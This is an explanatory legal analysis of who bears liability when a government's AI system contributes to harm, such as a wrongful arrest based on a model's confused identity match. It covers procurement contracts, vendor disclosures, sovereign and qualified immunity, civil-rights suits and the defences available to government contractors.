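Some of the contract terms would have helped. The March draft required a system to summarise its intermediate steps and provide links to, and relevant excerpts from, the sources behind an answer. An officer who followed the links would have seen two dates of birth. The clause in force gives the government the right to run its own automated tests for truthfulness and safety. An agency with that right could have tested the system for confused names before arresting anyone, which makes it harder to blame the vendor alone.

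The clause would not apply to most city police departments. Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA's contracts, but a department that buys directly from a vendor gets only the terms it negotiates.

### Who pays when a system fails?

Under their standard business terms, AI companies typically supply the service "as is", with no warranties (promises about quality) beyond those in the contract. The terms cap the company's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Many contracts also include a customer indemnity, which requires the customer to cover claims arising from its own use of the product.

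Suppose an agency pays $60,000 a year for the model and has to pay the detained man $100,000. Even if the agency proves that the vendor broke the contract, a cap of twelve months' fees limits its recovery to $60,000. The cap doesn't limit what the man can recover if he sues the vendor in tort, because he never agreed to it. But an enforceable customer indemnity could require the agency to reimburse the vendor for what it pays him.

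Federal contracts change some of these terms. Under the government's usual conditions for commercial products, the seller warrants that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. They also generally excuse the seller from consequential damages, which are the further losses that a defect leads to. The agency's payment to the man would probably count as one of these losses. The GSA clause overrides vendors' conflicting terms, but it deals with data and performance, so a cap on compensation for a wrongful arrest may not conflict with it.

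A vendor can't normally hold a federal agency to an open-ended indemnity either. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated, or to commit money before Congress appropriates it, unless another law allows it. A promise to cover whatever a vendor might someday owe could exceed any appropriation. Since 2013 a standard federal contract clause has made such promises unenforceable when they appear in a vendor's licence terms.

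The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996). Two chemical companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange to the government's specifications during the Vietnam War and later paid millions of dollars to settle veterans' claims. They asked the government to reimburse them, arguing that it had implicitly promised to do so. The Court refused, partly because the Act made it unlikely that any official had agreed to an open-ended indemnity. Congress can authorise exceptions and has done so for some unusually dangerous work.

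### State and city contracts

The Anti-Deficiency Act does not apply to states and cities. Many states have their own constitutional or statutory limits on indemnifying private companies, and their contracts often require the vendor to indemnify the government instead.

Under California's general provisions for information technology purchases, for example, the contractor covers third-party claims over injury, death or property damage caused by its negligence or misconduct. Its liability to the state is capped at the contract price, but the cap does not apply to its indemnity for bodily injury or property damage. These terms protect the state well if a machine hurts someone. It is much less clear that they help if a false match puts a man in jail for a week without bodily injury. The drafters may have been thinking of falling equipment and left out the harms that a records system is most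 likely to cause.

Axon sells police departments body cameras and software that drafts police reports. Its standard master agreement indemnifies the customer against third-party claims that result from Axon's negligence, except to the extent that the customer was also negligent. The customer remains responsible for how it uses the products. For services, the agreement caps Axon's total liability at the previous twelve months' payments. Making each side pay for its own negligence is reasonable in principle, but in the detention case the department would blame the summary and Axon would blame the officer. The city might spend more on the dispute than the cap would let it recover.

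Cities can negotiate changes to a vendor's standard contract, but a small department buying from a dominant supplier has little leverage. It may also have nobody who understands the technical risks well enough to know which changes to ask for.

### What if a vendor misstates its safeguards?

The False Claims Act gives the federal government a stronger remedy than an ordinary contract claim. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes another company to submit one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, which matters for AI because a vendor's own engineers are the people most likely to know that a filter doesn't work.

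In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with cybersecurity weaknesses and misrepresented their security. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had breached the systems. By the same logic, a vendor that invoices an agency for a monitoring service it knows has stopped working could be liable even if no one has been wrongly arrested.

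The GSA clause requires the main contractor to show compliance partly through its subcontractors' written attestations that they meet the terms. If the model's developer attests falsely, it could be liable for causing a false claim, even though it never invoiced the government.

The Act applies only if the misstatement was material, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government's continuing to pay in full despite knowing of a violation is very strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. An agency that renews the contract after hearing about the confused names therefore weakens the case against its vendor. Any recovery goes to the Treasury and the whistleblower, so the detained man gets nothing. The federal Act usually doesn't cover a city's purchase unless federal money paid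 for it, although many states have similar laws.

The larger obstacle is that vendors often say too little for anyone to prove them wrong. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a disclosure form that the GovAI Coalition wrote for its members to give to vendors. The coalition is a network of more than 600 public-sector organisations. The form has 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data, testing and intended use. The researchers interviewed nine people on the vendors' side and ten public employees. Two reviewers scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure).

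Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. More than half of the forms reported no performance results, and most of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. When vendors gave numbers, they rarely described the test behind them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset.

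The interviews help explain the gaps. Agencies wanted evidence about quality and risk, though some officials weren't looking for technical evidence, and one said of a product's programming, "I don't care". Vendors often treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worried about legal exposure and about competitors reading their answers. Both groups valued the form as a way to start a conversation, which Kuehnert and colleagues think is its best use.

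The sample is small and comes from vendors willing to fill in a voluntary form. Vendors that avoid the coalition might disclose even less, though they might tell a customer more in private than they would publish. The researchers worked closely with the coalition, which could have biased them in its favour, but their findings reflect poorly on its form.

Vague answers help vendors avoid liability. One vendor wrote "high accuracy" on its form, which is almost impossible to disprove. A specific statement such as "99% accuracy on police records with shared surnames" would be easy to test, and could support a fraud claim if the vendor knew it was false. Another vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". If the agency's own staff do that reviewing, the vendor is counting its customer's work as one of its own safeguards. A form requesting specific test results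 would be more useful than one with 23 open questions, but some vendors would then decline to answer.

### The outsider's problem

Even a well-drafted contract between an agency and an AI provider may not help the person harmed, who didn't sign it. American law lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that person enforceable rights, and courts are reluctant to find that intent in government contracts because nearly all of them benefit the public in some general way. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company failed to provide enough pressure, and New York's highest court held that the warehouse's owner could not sue. Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried that allowing the suit would expose the company to almost unlimited claims.

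The parties could solve this by adding a sentence to the contract that gives people harmed by the system a right to sue for breach. Vendors would resist or raise their prices, and an agency has little reason to insist, since the same lawsuit would expose its own mistakes. The man can still use the contract as evidence. If the vendor had promised to test whether the system mistook one person for another, that would help show that it foresaw the danger. He would first have to obtain the contract, though, and the March draft generally barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation unless the law required it.

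In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues against governing military AI through deals with individual companies, as the United States has been doing, because such deals bind only the parties and lack the public debate and durability of a statute. Even the vendor has trouble enforcing its terms. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to how the government is using its product must usually keep performing and seek a remedy later, most often money. Many military AI deals reportedly use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules and give the parties only the dispute procedures they negotiated. Anthropic's July 2025 prototype deal with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction" agreement.

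A vendor can threaten to end the contract over a disputed use, but termination comes after the use has happened and withdraws the whole product to stop one application. The vendor may also be unable to withdraw it. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that officials would use government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. Unlike contract terms, technical controls such as OpenAI's filters can stop a use when it happens. But Tillipman points out that nobody outside the deal knows which provision takes precedence if a filter blocks something the "all lawful purposes" term allows.

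The argument is convincing for secret military agreements, where outsiders see only the clauses a company chooses to publish. It is weaker for GSA's clause, which went through two rounds of public comment. Tillipman objected in March to the draft's ban on refusals, and GSA removed the ban in June. In October Tillipman told Will that "hallelujah" was the right reaction to the near-disappearance of the unbiased AI principles. Tillipman also praised a new definition of protected government information that resembles Tillipman's own proposal. Still, GSA can rescind a class deviation without asking Congress. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned in the same article that an official could still use the clause's language on accuracy and objectivity to "force the hand of a vendor".

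Under a statute, the government would still be the first to decide what is lawful, but the statute could let someone other than the vendor challenge that decision, including the person the government detained.

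## When can an injured person sue the agency?

A person wrongly jailed after an AI-assisted decision usually can't enforce the contract between the agency and its AI provider, so he needs a claim of his own against those who jailed him. His chances depend on whether the officer worked for the federal government or for a city. The United States is generally immune from suits over its policies but may have to pay when an employee carries them out carelessly. Under federal civil rights law, a city can be liable for harm caused by its policies, but not for its employees' carelessness.

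### Suing the United States

Sovereign immunity means nobody can sue a government for damages without its consent. Congress gave broad but incomplete consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The United States must pay for the negligent or wrongful acts of its employees at work if a private person would be liable for the same act under the law of the state where it happened. The man would therefore sue for false arrest or negligence under state law. He must first file a claim with the agency within two years, and he can go to court once the agency refuses or lets six months pass. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

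The Act covers only the acts of employees, and a model isn't an employee, so the man has to identify a person who did something wrong. He also has to prove fault, because the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from military planes' sonic booms, that the Act does not allow strict liability. If a state made everyone who uses an AI model strictly liable for its mistakes, private companies would have to pay under that law but the United States would not.

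Contractors aren't employees either, because Congress left them out of the Act's definition of a "federal agency", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor … Are Not Preempted*. If a software firm's staff failed to pass on the model's "verify identity" warning, the United States is not liable for that mistake unless agency officials controlled the details of the firm's work. The man could argue that officials were careless in choosing or supervising the firm, but the government is usually immune for those decisions. He would have to sue the firm, which may have defences as a government contractor.

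The consent also has 13 exceptions. One bars claims for 11 intentional torts. A 1974 amendment, the law-enforcement proviso, restores claims for six of them, including false arrest, when an "investigative or law enforcement officer" commits them. The term means someone with the power to search, seize evidence or make arrests. The officer who detained the man qualifies, but a civilian analyst who ran the search probably doesn't. The six don't include libel or slander, so if the agency had only told the man's employer that he was a burglary suspect, he couldn't sue the United States for defamation.

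The Act also excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war and claims that arise in a foreign country. As a result, people whom soldiers abroad wrongly detain or injure because of a model's output almost never have a claim under the Act.

### Policy choices and careless mistakes

The largest obstacle is the discretionary function exception, which keeps the United States immune for policy choices "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The Supreme Court set out a two-step test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). First, the exception does not apply if a statute, regulation or policy "specifically prescribes" what the employee must do, because the employee then has no choice. Second, if the employee did have a choice, the government is immune only if it was the kind of judgment that involves public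 policy, meaning social, economic or political considerations. *Gaubert* gave the example of an official who drives carelessly on government business and hits another car. Driving involves constant choices, but they aren't policy decisions, so the victim can sue.

The man's lawyers could attack four separate decisions, and the test treats them differently.

The United States is almost certainly immune from a claim that the agency should have bought a more accurate model, even if officials chose badly, because choosing a product involves weighing price, accuracy, security and the needs of staff. An injured person has a stronger claim if the agency skipped the testing that White House memorandum M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI. In *Berkovitz*, the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without receiving safety data that the rules required.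 The Supreme Court let that claim proceed because the agency had no discretion to license the vaccine without the data. But M-25-21 allows written waivers and leaves agencies some freedom over how they test, so a claim that the agency did no testing might survive, while a claim that it tested poorly would not.

The threshold is the minimum confidence score at which the model identifies someone as a suspect. Lowering it catches more burglars but produces more false matches, and the discretionary function exception protects this kind of trade-off. Under *Gaubert*, a decision can be protected if it is open to policy analysis, even if nobody analysed it. An official who kept the vendor's default setting without considering it could probably claim the same immunity as one who spent a month studying error rates. That seems too generous, but the alternative would require judges to investigate what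 officials were thinking.

The man's best claim is that the officer ignored a written verification rule. If the agency's manual requires officers to confirm a date of birth in two records before detaining anyone, the officer had no choice to make, and the exception does not apply. But if the manual says only that "officers should verify identity where practicable," it leaves room for judgment, and the government would argue that the officer exercised it. The test also gives agencies a bad incentive, since a lawyer trying to protect the agency from lawsuits might advise it not to write a firm rule.

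The arrest is the hardest of the four to predict. The officer had a choice, but treating "possible match" as proof looks more like careless driving than like policy. The Fourth Circuit has held that the exception doesn't protect "individual carelessness or laziness", and the Third Circuit has held that officials never have discretion to violate the Constitution, but other courts read the exception much more broadly.

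Because of these differences, much of the litigation would be about how to describe the case. The government's lawyers would call it a challenge to the purchase or the threshold, while the man's lawyers would be wise to focus on the officer and the date of birth.

### The wrong house in Atlanta

The closest precedent for the arrest involves a much simpler machine. Before dawn on October 18, 2017, an FBI SWAT team with warrants for a suspected gang hideout raided a house on the wrong street in suburban Atlanta. The officers broke down the door and set off a flash-bang grenade. They dragged Toi Cliatt from a closet and handcuffed him while one of them aimed a weapon at his partner, Trina Martin. Martin's seven-year-old son was also in the house.

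The U.S. Supreme Court's *Martin v. United States* (2025) recounts how this happened. The team's leader, Special Agent Lawrence Guerra, had visited the correct house beforehand to record what it looked like. Guerra said that on the day of the raid a personal GPS device led him to the wrong house. Nobody could confirm this, because he had thrown the device away. The agents apparently missed the street sign, the number on the mailbox, and a car in the driveway that had not been there on the earlier visit. They discovered the mistake when an officer saw the address on some mail.

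The family sued the United States and the agents. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled against the family using two rules that no other circuit had adopted. The first, which helped plaintiffs, was that the law-enforcement proviso overrides every exception in the Act, including the one for discretionary functions. The second let the government defeat a claim by showing that an officer's acts had "some nexus" with federal policy and could reasonably count as complying with federal law.

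On June 12, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both rules. It held that the proviso overrides only the exception for intentional torts, and that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the government no such extra defence. It sent the case back without deciding whether the discretionary function exception covers wrong-house raids. Although the family won, the decision removed the rule that had protected their false-arrest and assault claims from that exception. The American Constitution Society (2025), a liberal lawyers' group, criticized the justices for choosing to "gently nudge" the lower court instead of telling it what to do.

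Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, went further in a separate opinion. She compared the raid to the careless driving in *Gaubert*, and found it hard to see any policy judgment in relying on a GPS or failing to read a house number. Congress had passed the law-enforcement proviso in response to raids in Collinsville, Illinois, in April 1973, when state and federal officers broke into the homes of two innocent couples. She argued that any reading of the Act should allow liability in the cases that led Congress to amend it.

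Manins (2026) reported in *Atlanta family’s landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges* that three Eleventh Circuit judges still ended the family's claims against the United States on October 7, 2026. The judges said the court's own precedents barred the claims, but they called those precedents "a mess" and thought they conflicted with what Congress intended. The main difficulty is probably the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Mackie L. Shivers, Jr. v. USA* (2021), which concerned a federal inmate whose cellmate attacked him. It suggests that the exception applies unless federal law specifically prescribes what the employee must do. That reading stops after the first step of the Supreme Court's test, and according to Sotomayor even the government did not defend it before the justices.

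A panel of three judges cannot overrule earlier decisions of its own court. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) applied this rule in a July maritime case, following an old ruling "no matter how right" the plaintiffs might be about its flaws. The *Martin* judges therefore urged the full court to reconsider. By late November, the full court was deciding whether to do so, according to *Martin v. United States*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

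For now, if a federal officer in Georgia trusts a model's summary without reading the dates of birth, the United States would probably be immune unless a rule required the officer to check them. The same suit would have a much better chance in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit. Claims over FBI agents' conduct can succeed elsewhere too. Law360's *5th Circ. Says Feds Liable For Hostage Death, But Cuts Award* reports that the Fifth Circuit upheld the government's liability under the Act for an FBI agent's shooting of a kidnapping victim.

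### Suing the federal officer

The October ruling did let the family's claims against Guerra personally go to trial, but such suits rarely get that far. For ordinary torts, the Westfall Act of 1988 makes the United States the defendant in place of any employee who was acting within the scope of the job. If the United States is immune, the victim still can't sue the employee.

That leaves constitutional claims. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. The Court approved two more kinds of claim by 1980 and has refused to add any since. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it told judges not to extend *Bivens* to a new context if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create the remedy. A raid on a family home is close to the original case, but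 a street arrest based on an AI summary might not be, and a judge could easily find a reason to leave the question to Congress.

A plaintiff who gets past *Bivens* still faces qualified immunity, which protects an official from damages unless the official violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. That usually requires an earlier case with similar facts. A trial judge gave Guerra this immunity in 2022. The appeals judges took it away because a reasonable jury could find that Guerra "failed to engage in reasonable efforts to avoid error". Manins adds that the judges noted the three houses and the cross street between the two addresses, and the lack of any explanation for throwing the GPS away.

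This part of the case is the most useful to anyone the police detain because of a machine's mistake. If using a GPS device doesn't excuse an officer from reading the number on a mailbox, using an AI summary shouldn't excuse an officer from reading a date of birth. A jury could still side with Guerra, since the judges had to view the evidence in the family's favour. The missing device also shows the risk of losing evidence. If an agency deletes the AI summary that led to an arrest, nobody can establish whether it carried a warning.

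The result is also rather strange, because the Senate committee behind the 1974 proviso wanted victims of such raids to be able to sue both the agents and the government. Currently, the family may recover from one agent but not from the FBI, which could have required its teams to check the address.

### Suing a city, a state or their officers

If the officer works for a city, the main law is Section 1983, a civil rights statute from 1871. It lets people sue any "person" who violates their federal rights while acting under state authority. The man would have to show a constitutional violation, and negligence generally isn't one.

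*Baker v. McCollan* (1979) shows how hard that can be. Texas officers jailed Linnie McCollan for several days because his brother had been using his name. The Supreme Court held that McCollan had no constitutional claim against the sheriff, since the officers had a valid warrant and three days in the sheriff's jail was too short to violate due process. It added that jailing someone despite repeated protests of innocence could violate due process if it lasted long enough. The man in the detention case has a stronger claim if the officer had no warrant. An arrest without a warrant requires probable cause, and a judge must ordinarily review it within 48 hours. Holding him for a week without that review would probably violate the Constitution, regardless of the model's output.

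In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that cities can be sued as "persons" but are liable only when their own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because they employ the officer. A written instruction to detain whoever the model identifies would be a policy. A long-standing habit of skipping the identity check could be a custom if supervisors knew about it and tolerated it. The man could also argue that the city failed to train its officers to use the model, but he would have to show deliberate indifference. Courts usually expect a pattern of similar violations, so he may lose this claim unless the police had already jailed several other people over a shared surname.

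A city has no qualified immunity, so once the man proves a policy, it can't defend itself by saying the law was unclear. A police chief's choice of a low threshold could be the policy that makes the city liable, even though the same choice would be a federal agency's best defence. If an officer ignores a written verification rule, the man has his best claim against the United States, but under Section 1983 the violation is a city's best defence. Many states fill some of this gap by letting people sue cities for their employees' ordinary negligence, though often with caps on damages, short deadlines and a discretionary immunity of their own.

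City officers have the same qualified immunity as federal officers. Few courts have decided when relying on an AI summary violates the Constitution, so an officer can argue that no clearly established rule prohibited it. That argument is stronger for newer tools, which is a bad result when agencies have barely tested them. The man's lawyers would answer that the rule against arresting people without probable cause is long established and applies whatever software the police use.

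An injured person can sue employees other than the arresting officer. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Aguirre-Jarquin v. Seminole County* (2025), the plaintiff sued a deputy sheriff, a crime-scene analyst and a fingerprint examiner personally, along with the sheriff's office. An employee who ran the model and passed on its answer as a confirmed match could face a similar suit.

States have the strongest protection. The Supreme Court has held that a state is not a "person" under Section 1983, and the Eleventh Amendment generally bars damages suits against states in federal court. State police and state benefits agencies share that immunity, as do some sheriffs. In Alabama, for example, a sheriff enforcing the law acts for the state, not the county. When the state is immune, a victim can bring only the claims that the state allows against itself. Michigan, for example, has allowed claims for damages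 under its constitution.

### Remedies other than damages

Someone who can't get damages may still get a court order. If that person is in jail, the most useful order is a writ of habeas corpus, which requires the jailer to justify holding them or let them go.

The Administrative Procedure Act waives federal agencies' immunity from suits that seek something other than money damages. A court can set aside a final agency action that is unlawful or "arbitrary", for example because officials ignored evidence that a model confuses people with the same surname. A challenge works best against a formal decision, such as a rule for calculating benefits or the denial of a licence. Buying a model or making a single arrest may not count as a final agency action. States are immune from suit themselves, but the Supreme Court's *Ex parte Young* (1908) lets a person sue the responsible state official for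 an order to stop breaking federal law.

A person who has already been harmed often can't get such an order. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked Adolph Lyons during a traffic stop, but the Supreme Court refused to let him seek an injunction against chokeholds because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. The detained man might do better, because he still has the same surname and the model could well name him again if the agency has not corrected its files. Even so, an order might help only him, because *Trump v. CASA* (2025) limited the power of federal judges to issue injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit. A broader order would usually need a class action.

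Due process claims can change how an agency makes decisions. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to make a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. If a state uses a model to cut off disability payments, a judge might order it to tell people that it used a model, explain the result in terms they can challenge, and give them a hearing. A measured error rate would be strong evidence in such a case, which gives agencies another reason to test their systems but could also discourage some from testing them.

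Court orders can sometimes produce money too. In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), the Supreme Court distinguished damages from an order that the federal government pay what a statute requires. If a federal agency wrongly denies someone a benefit, that person can therefore often recover the benefit itself. Recovering from a state is harder because, under *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), federal courts can order states to pay future benefits but not those they wrongly withheld in the past. Neither rule lets people recover for a week in jail, or for an eviction or untreated illness that followed a missed payment.

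### Is the immunity justified?

Defenders of immunity begin with the separation of powers. They argue that voters and legislatures should set policy, and that a tort suit would let a judge revise it afterwards. In the detention case, the court sees the man the model wrongly named but not the burglars a stricter threshold would have missed. The argument is strongest in war. Justice Samuel Alito made it in an April 2026 dissent about a suit against a military contractor. According to the Congressional Research Service, he warned that lawsuits could expose military decisions in a combat zone to court scrutiny, require sensitive testimony and distract service members from their work.

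Taxes pay for damages against an agency, and legislatures want to decide how that money is spent. One large judgment could cost a small city a year's budget for social services. Officials who fear lawsuits may also refuse useful tools or add so many checks that people wait months for a benefit.

Immunity leaves the loss from a mistake with one person, who did nothing wrong and had no say in which model the agency bought, instead of spreading it among millions of taxpayers. In a news release that Manins quotes, Patrick Jaicomo, who represents the Atlanta family for the Institute for Justice, said that the October ruling shows how hard it is even for "completely blameless" victims to get a remedy. Immunity also weakens an agency's reason to be careful, though liability might encourage less care than one would hope, because a central federal fund, not the agency's own budget, pays most judgments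 under the Tort Claims Act.

The policy argument is persuasive for the purchase and the threshold. It is much weaker for the arrest, because officials don't need protection from lawsuits over a misread date of birth. The Supreme Court's two-step test already distinguishes the first two decisions from the arrest, and the full Eleventh Circuit could fix much of the problem by applying the second step. Qualified immunity is harder to defend for new technology, since it leaves the first people harmed without a remedy because no earlier case clearly established their rights.

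The table sets out the man's options against each possible defendant.

| Whom he can sue | For what | Under which rule | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Damages for an employee's negligence or false arrest | Federal Tort Claims Act | Discretionary function exception |
| Federal agency or its head | An order setting aside an unlawful decision | Administrative Procedure Act | There must be a final agency action |
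| Federal officer personally | Damages for violating the Constitution | *Bivens* | Courts refuse new kinds of claim; qualified immunity |
| City or county | Damages or an order to stop | Section 1983 and *Monell* | Its policy or custom must have caused the violation |
| City or county | Damages for an employee's negligence | State tort law | Caps, deadlines and state immunities |
| State | Damages | Whatever claims the state allows against itself | The state's immunity |
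| State official in an official capacity | An order to stop breaking federal law | Section 1983 and *Ex parte Young* | No payment for past harm |
| State or city officer personally | Damages for violating federal rights | Section 1983 | Qualified immunity |

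## When does a vendor share the government's protection?

The man in the detention case can also sue the vendor, which has no sovereign immunity of its own. But the Supreme Court has created two possible defences for federal contractors that did what the government told them to do. The Yearsley defence covers work that the government validly authorised and directed, and the Boyle defence covers products that follow a design the government approved.

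Neither defence normally helps a company that sells to a city police department, because both exist to protect federal decisions. Vendors to states and cities depend on state law, which can offer less protection. In 2015, for example, the Texas Supreme Court refused to extend a toll-road authority's immunity to an engineering firm after a family blamed the firm's own design choices for a fatal crash.

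### The river dikes

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government, and the diverted current washed away about 95 acres of a Nebraska family's land. The paddle wheels of the company's steamboats sped up the erosion, but the land would have washed away anyway. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable, because the government had "authorized and directed" the work and Congress had the power to approve it. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no valid authority to give.

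The family could still sue the United States, which the Constitution required to pay them if the erosion amounted to a taking of their property. The Court indicated that the company would have escaped liability even without a taking, but the rule is much harsher when the government is immune too. A person wrongly jailed because of a choice the agency made could then recover from neither the government nor the vendor for that choice.

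### The helicopter hatch

On April 27, 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but couldn't get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that water pressure held the outward-opening escape hatch shut and that other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law sometimes displaces state tort law and defeats a claim against a manufacturer over a military design. The government is immune for its own choice of design, which may trade some safety for combat effectiveness. The majority thought a suit against the manufacturer would let courts second-guess the same choice, and that contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk.

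A manufacturer must meet three conditions to use the defence. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the manufacturer must have warned the government of any dangers known to the manufacturer but not to the government. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in question. The third exists because a manufacturer could otherwise keep quiet about a danger, keep the contract and owe nothing. The warning requirement is less effective against a vendor that avoids learning about dangers, because a company that never tests whether its model confuses surnames has no known danger to report.

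The majority gave two examples of cases the defence would not cover. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no real interest in that feature. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can obey both the contract and a state rule requiring some safety feature. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether Sikorsky qualified for the defence. It sent the case back because the appeals court might have decided factual questions that belonged to the jury.

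Boyle also has no effect on claims under federal law. The Reason Foundation's *How Does Privatization Affect Government Liability?* makes this point about a case in which the Navy's advertising agency sent people unwanted text messages.

### A defence, not an immunity

In *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Jose Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a contractor does not share the government's immunity when it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Navy had approved a recruiting campaign by text message on the condition that the messages go only to people who had opted in. In May 2006, a subcontractor sent them to more than 100,000 phones, including that of Jose Gomez, who said he had never agreed to receive any. Federal law allows recipients at least $500 for each message sent without consent. Gomez could not sue the Navy, but the contractor was not protected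 by the Navy's immunity.

Federal communications law made the agency responsible for its subcontractor's violation, even though the subcontractor had sent the messages. The Navy had also relied on the agency's assurance that everyone on the list had consented. A software firm that assures a government agency that another company's filters work is in a similar position, although state law might treat the subcontractor differently.

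The opinion still described contractors as having a limited "immunity", which some lawyers took to mean that a contractor could avoid being sued at all. Inside Government Contracts (2016) described Yearsley as a shield "from suit". The Court rejected that reading ten years later.

GEO Group runs a private detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for federal immigration authorities. Alejandro Menocal, a detainee there in 2014, sued on behalf of the detainees. GEO made them clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that its government contract had authorised both policies. A trial judge disagreed, finding that GEO had developed them on its own, and GEO appealed immediately.

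In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that GEO Group had appealed too early. An immunity protects even a defendant who broke the law, so it includes a right to avoid trial, and a defendant can usually appeal at once when a judge denies it. In a defence on the merits, the defendant argues that it did nothing unlawful. Justice Elena Kagan treated Yearsley as a defence on the merits because its protection "runs out" as soon as a contractor exceeds its authority or acts on an invalid order. A contractor that loses on Yearsley before trial must therefore wait for the final judgment to appeal. Justice Alito agreed with the result but called this reasoning oversimplified, since qualified immunity also often depends on whether the defendant broke the law.

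The ruling makes these cases more expensive for vendors. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026), by lawyers who represent contractors, predicts that more cases will go through discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial, and that plaintiffs will have more leverage in settlement talks. For an AI company, discovery could include training records, internal test results and logs. A vendor facing a $100,000 claim might settle even with a good defence, because proving it would cost more than the claim. But the old practice was hard to defend. GEO's appeal lasted from 2022 to 2026, and twelve years after his detention Menocal had not had a trial.

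Vendors have few other ways to end a lawsuit early. A trial judge can allow an immediate appeal on an important legal question, but rarely does. The justices also left open whether government contractors can claim qualified immunity. The Court denied that immunity to guards at a private prison in 1997, but in 2012 granted it to a lawyer whom a city had hired temporarily. A large AI company with a continuing contract looks more like the company that ran the prison than like the lawyer.

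### The bombing at Bagram

In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, who worked for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, had confronted him before he could reach a larger crowd. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

Both the military and Fluor contributed to the disaster. The military required Fluor to hire Afghans wherever possible and cleared Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. Fluor had to escort him whenever he was away from his work site and keep him in constant view, but it relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran. According to the Army's investigation, Nayeb borrowed tools he didn't need for his job, used them to build the bomb on the base, and went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. The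 Army concluded that Fluor's complacency and poor supervision were the primary contributing factor.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court let the suit proceed by six votes to three. It held that federal law does not displace a state claim over conduct that the government "neither ordered nor authorized", even in a war zone. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, separated the government's decisions from the contractor's. The military had decided that Fluor should hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Similarly, an agency that decides to use AI to look for suspects hasn't decided that the vendor may stop checking its logs.

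Thomas also restated the limits of *Boyle*, writing that state claims generally survive if the product was a stock model or if the government's specifications didn't address the defect. Hencely's case involved services, not a product, so the remark about stock models wasn't necessary to the decision. Lower courts will probably follow it anyway, since *Boyle* had already given the same example.

Justice Alito's dissent, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined, would have ended the suit because the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone. Its most useful argument for other settings is that a contractor could have to pay for harm the government helped cause. Fluor planned to blame the military, the "empty chair" that Hencely couldn't sue. If South Carolina's rule of joint and several liability applies, Fluor could owe Hencely full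 compensation even if the military was also negligent. Alito also worried that contractors in combat would weigh a commander's orders against what a jury might think years later.

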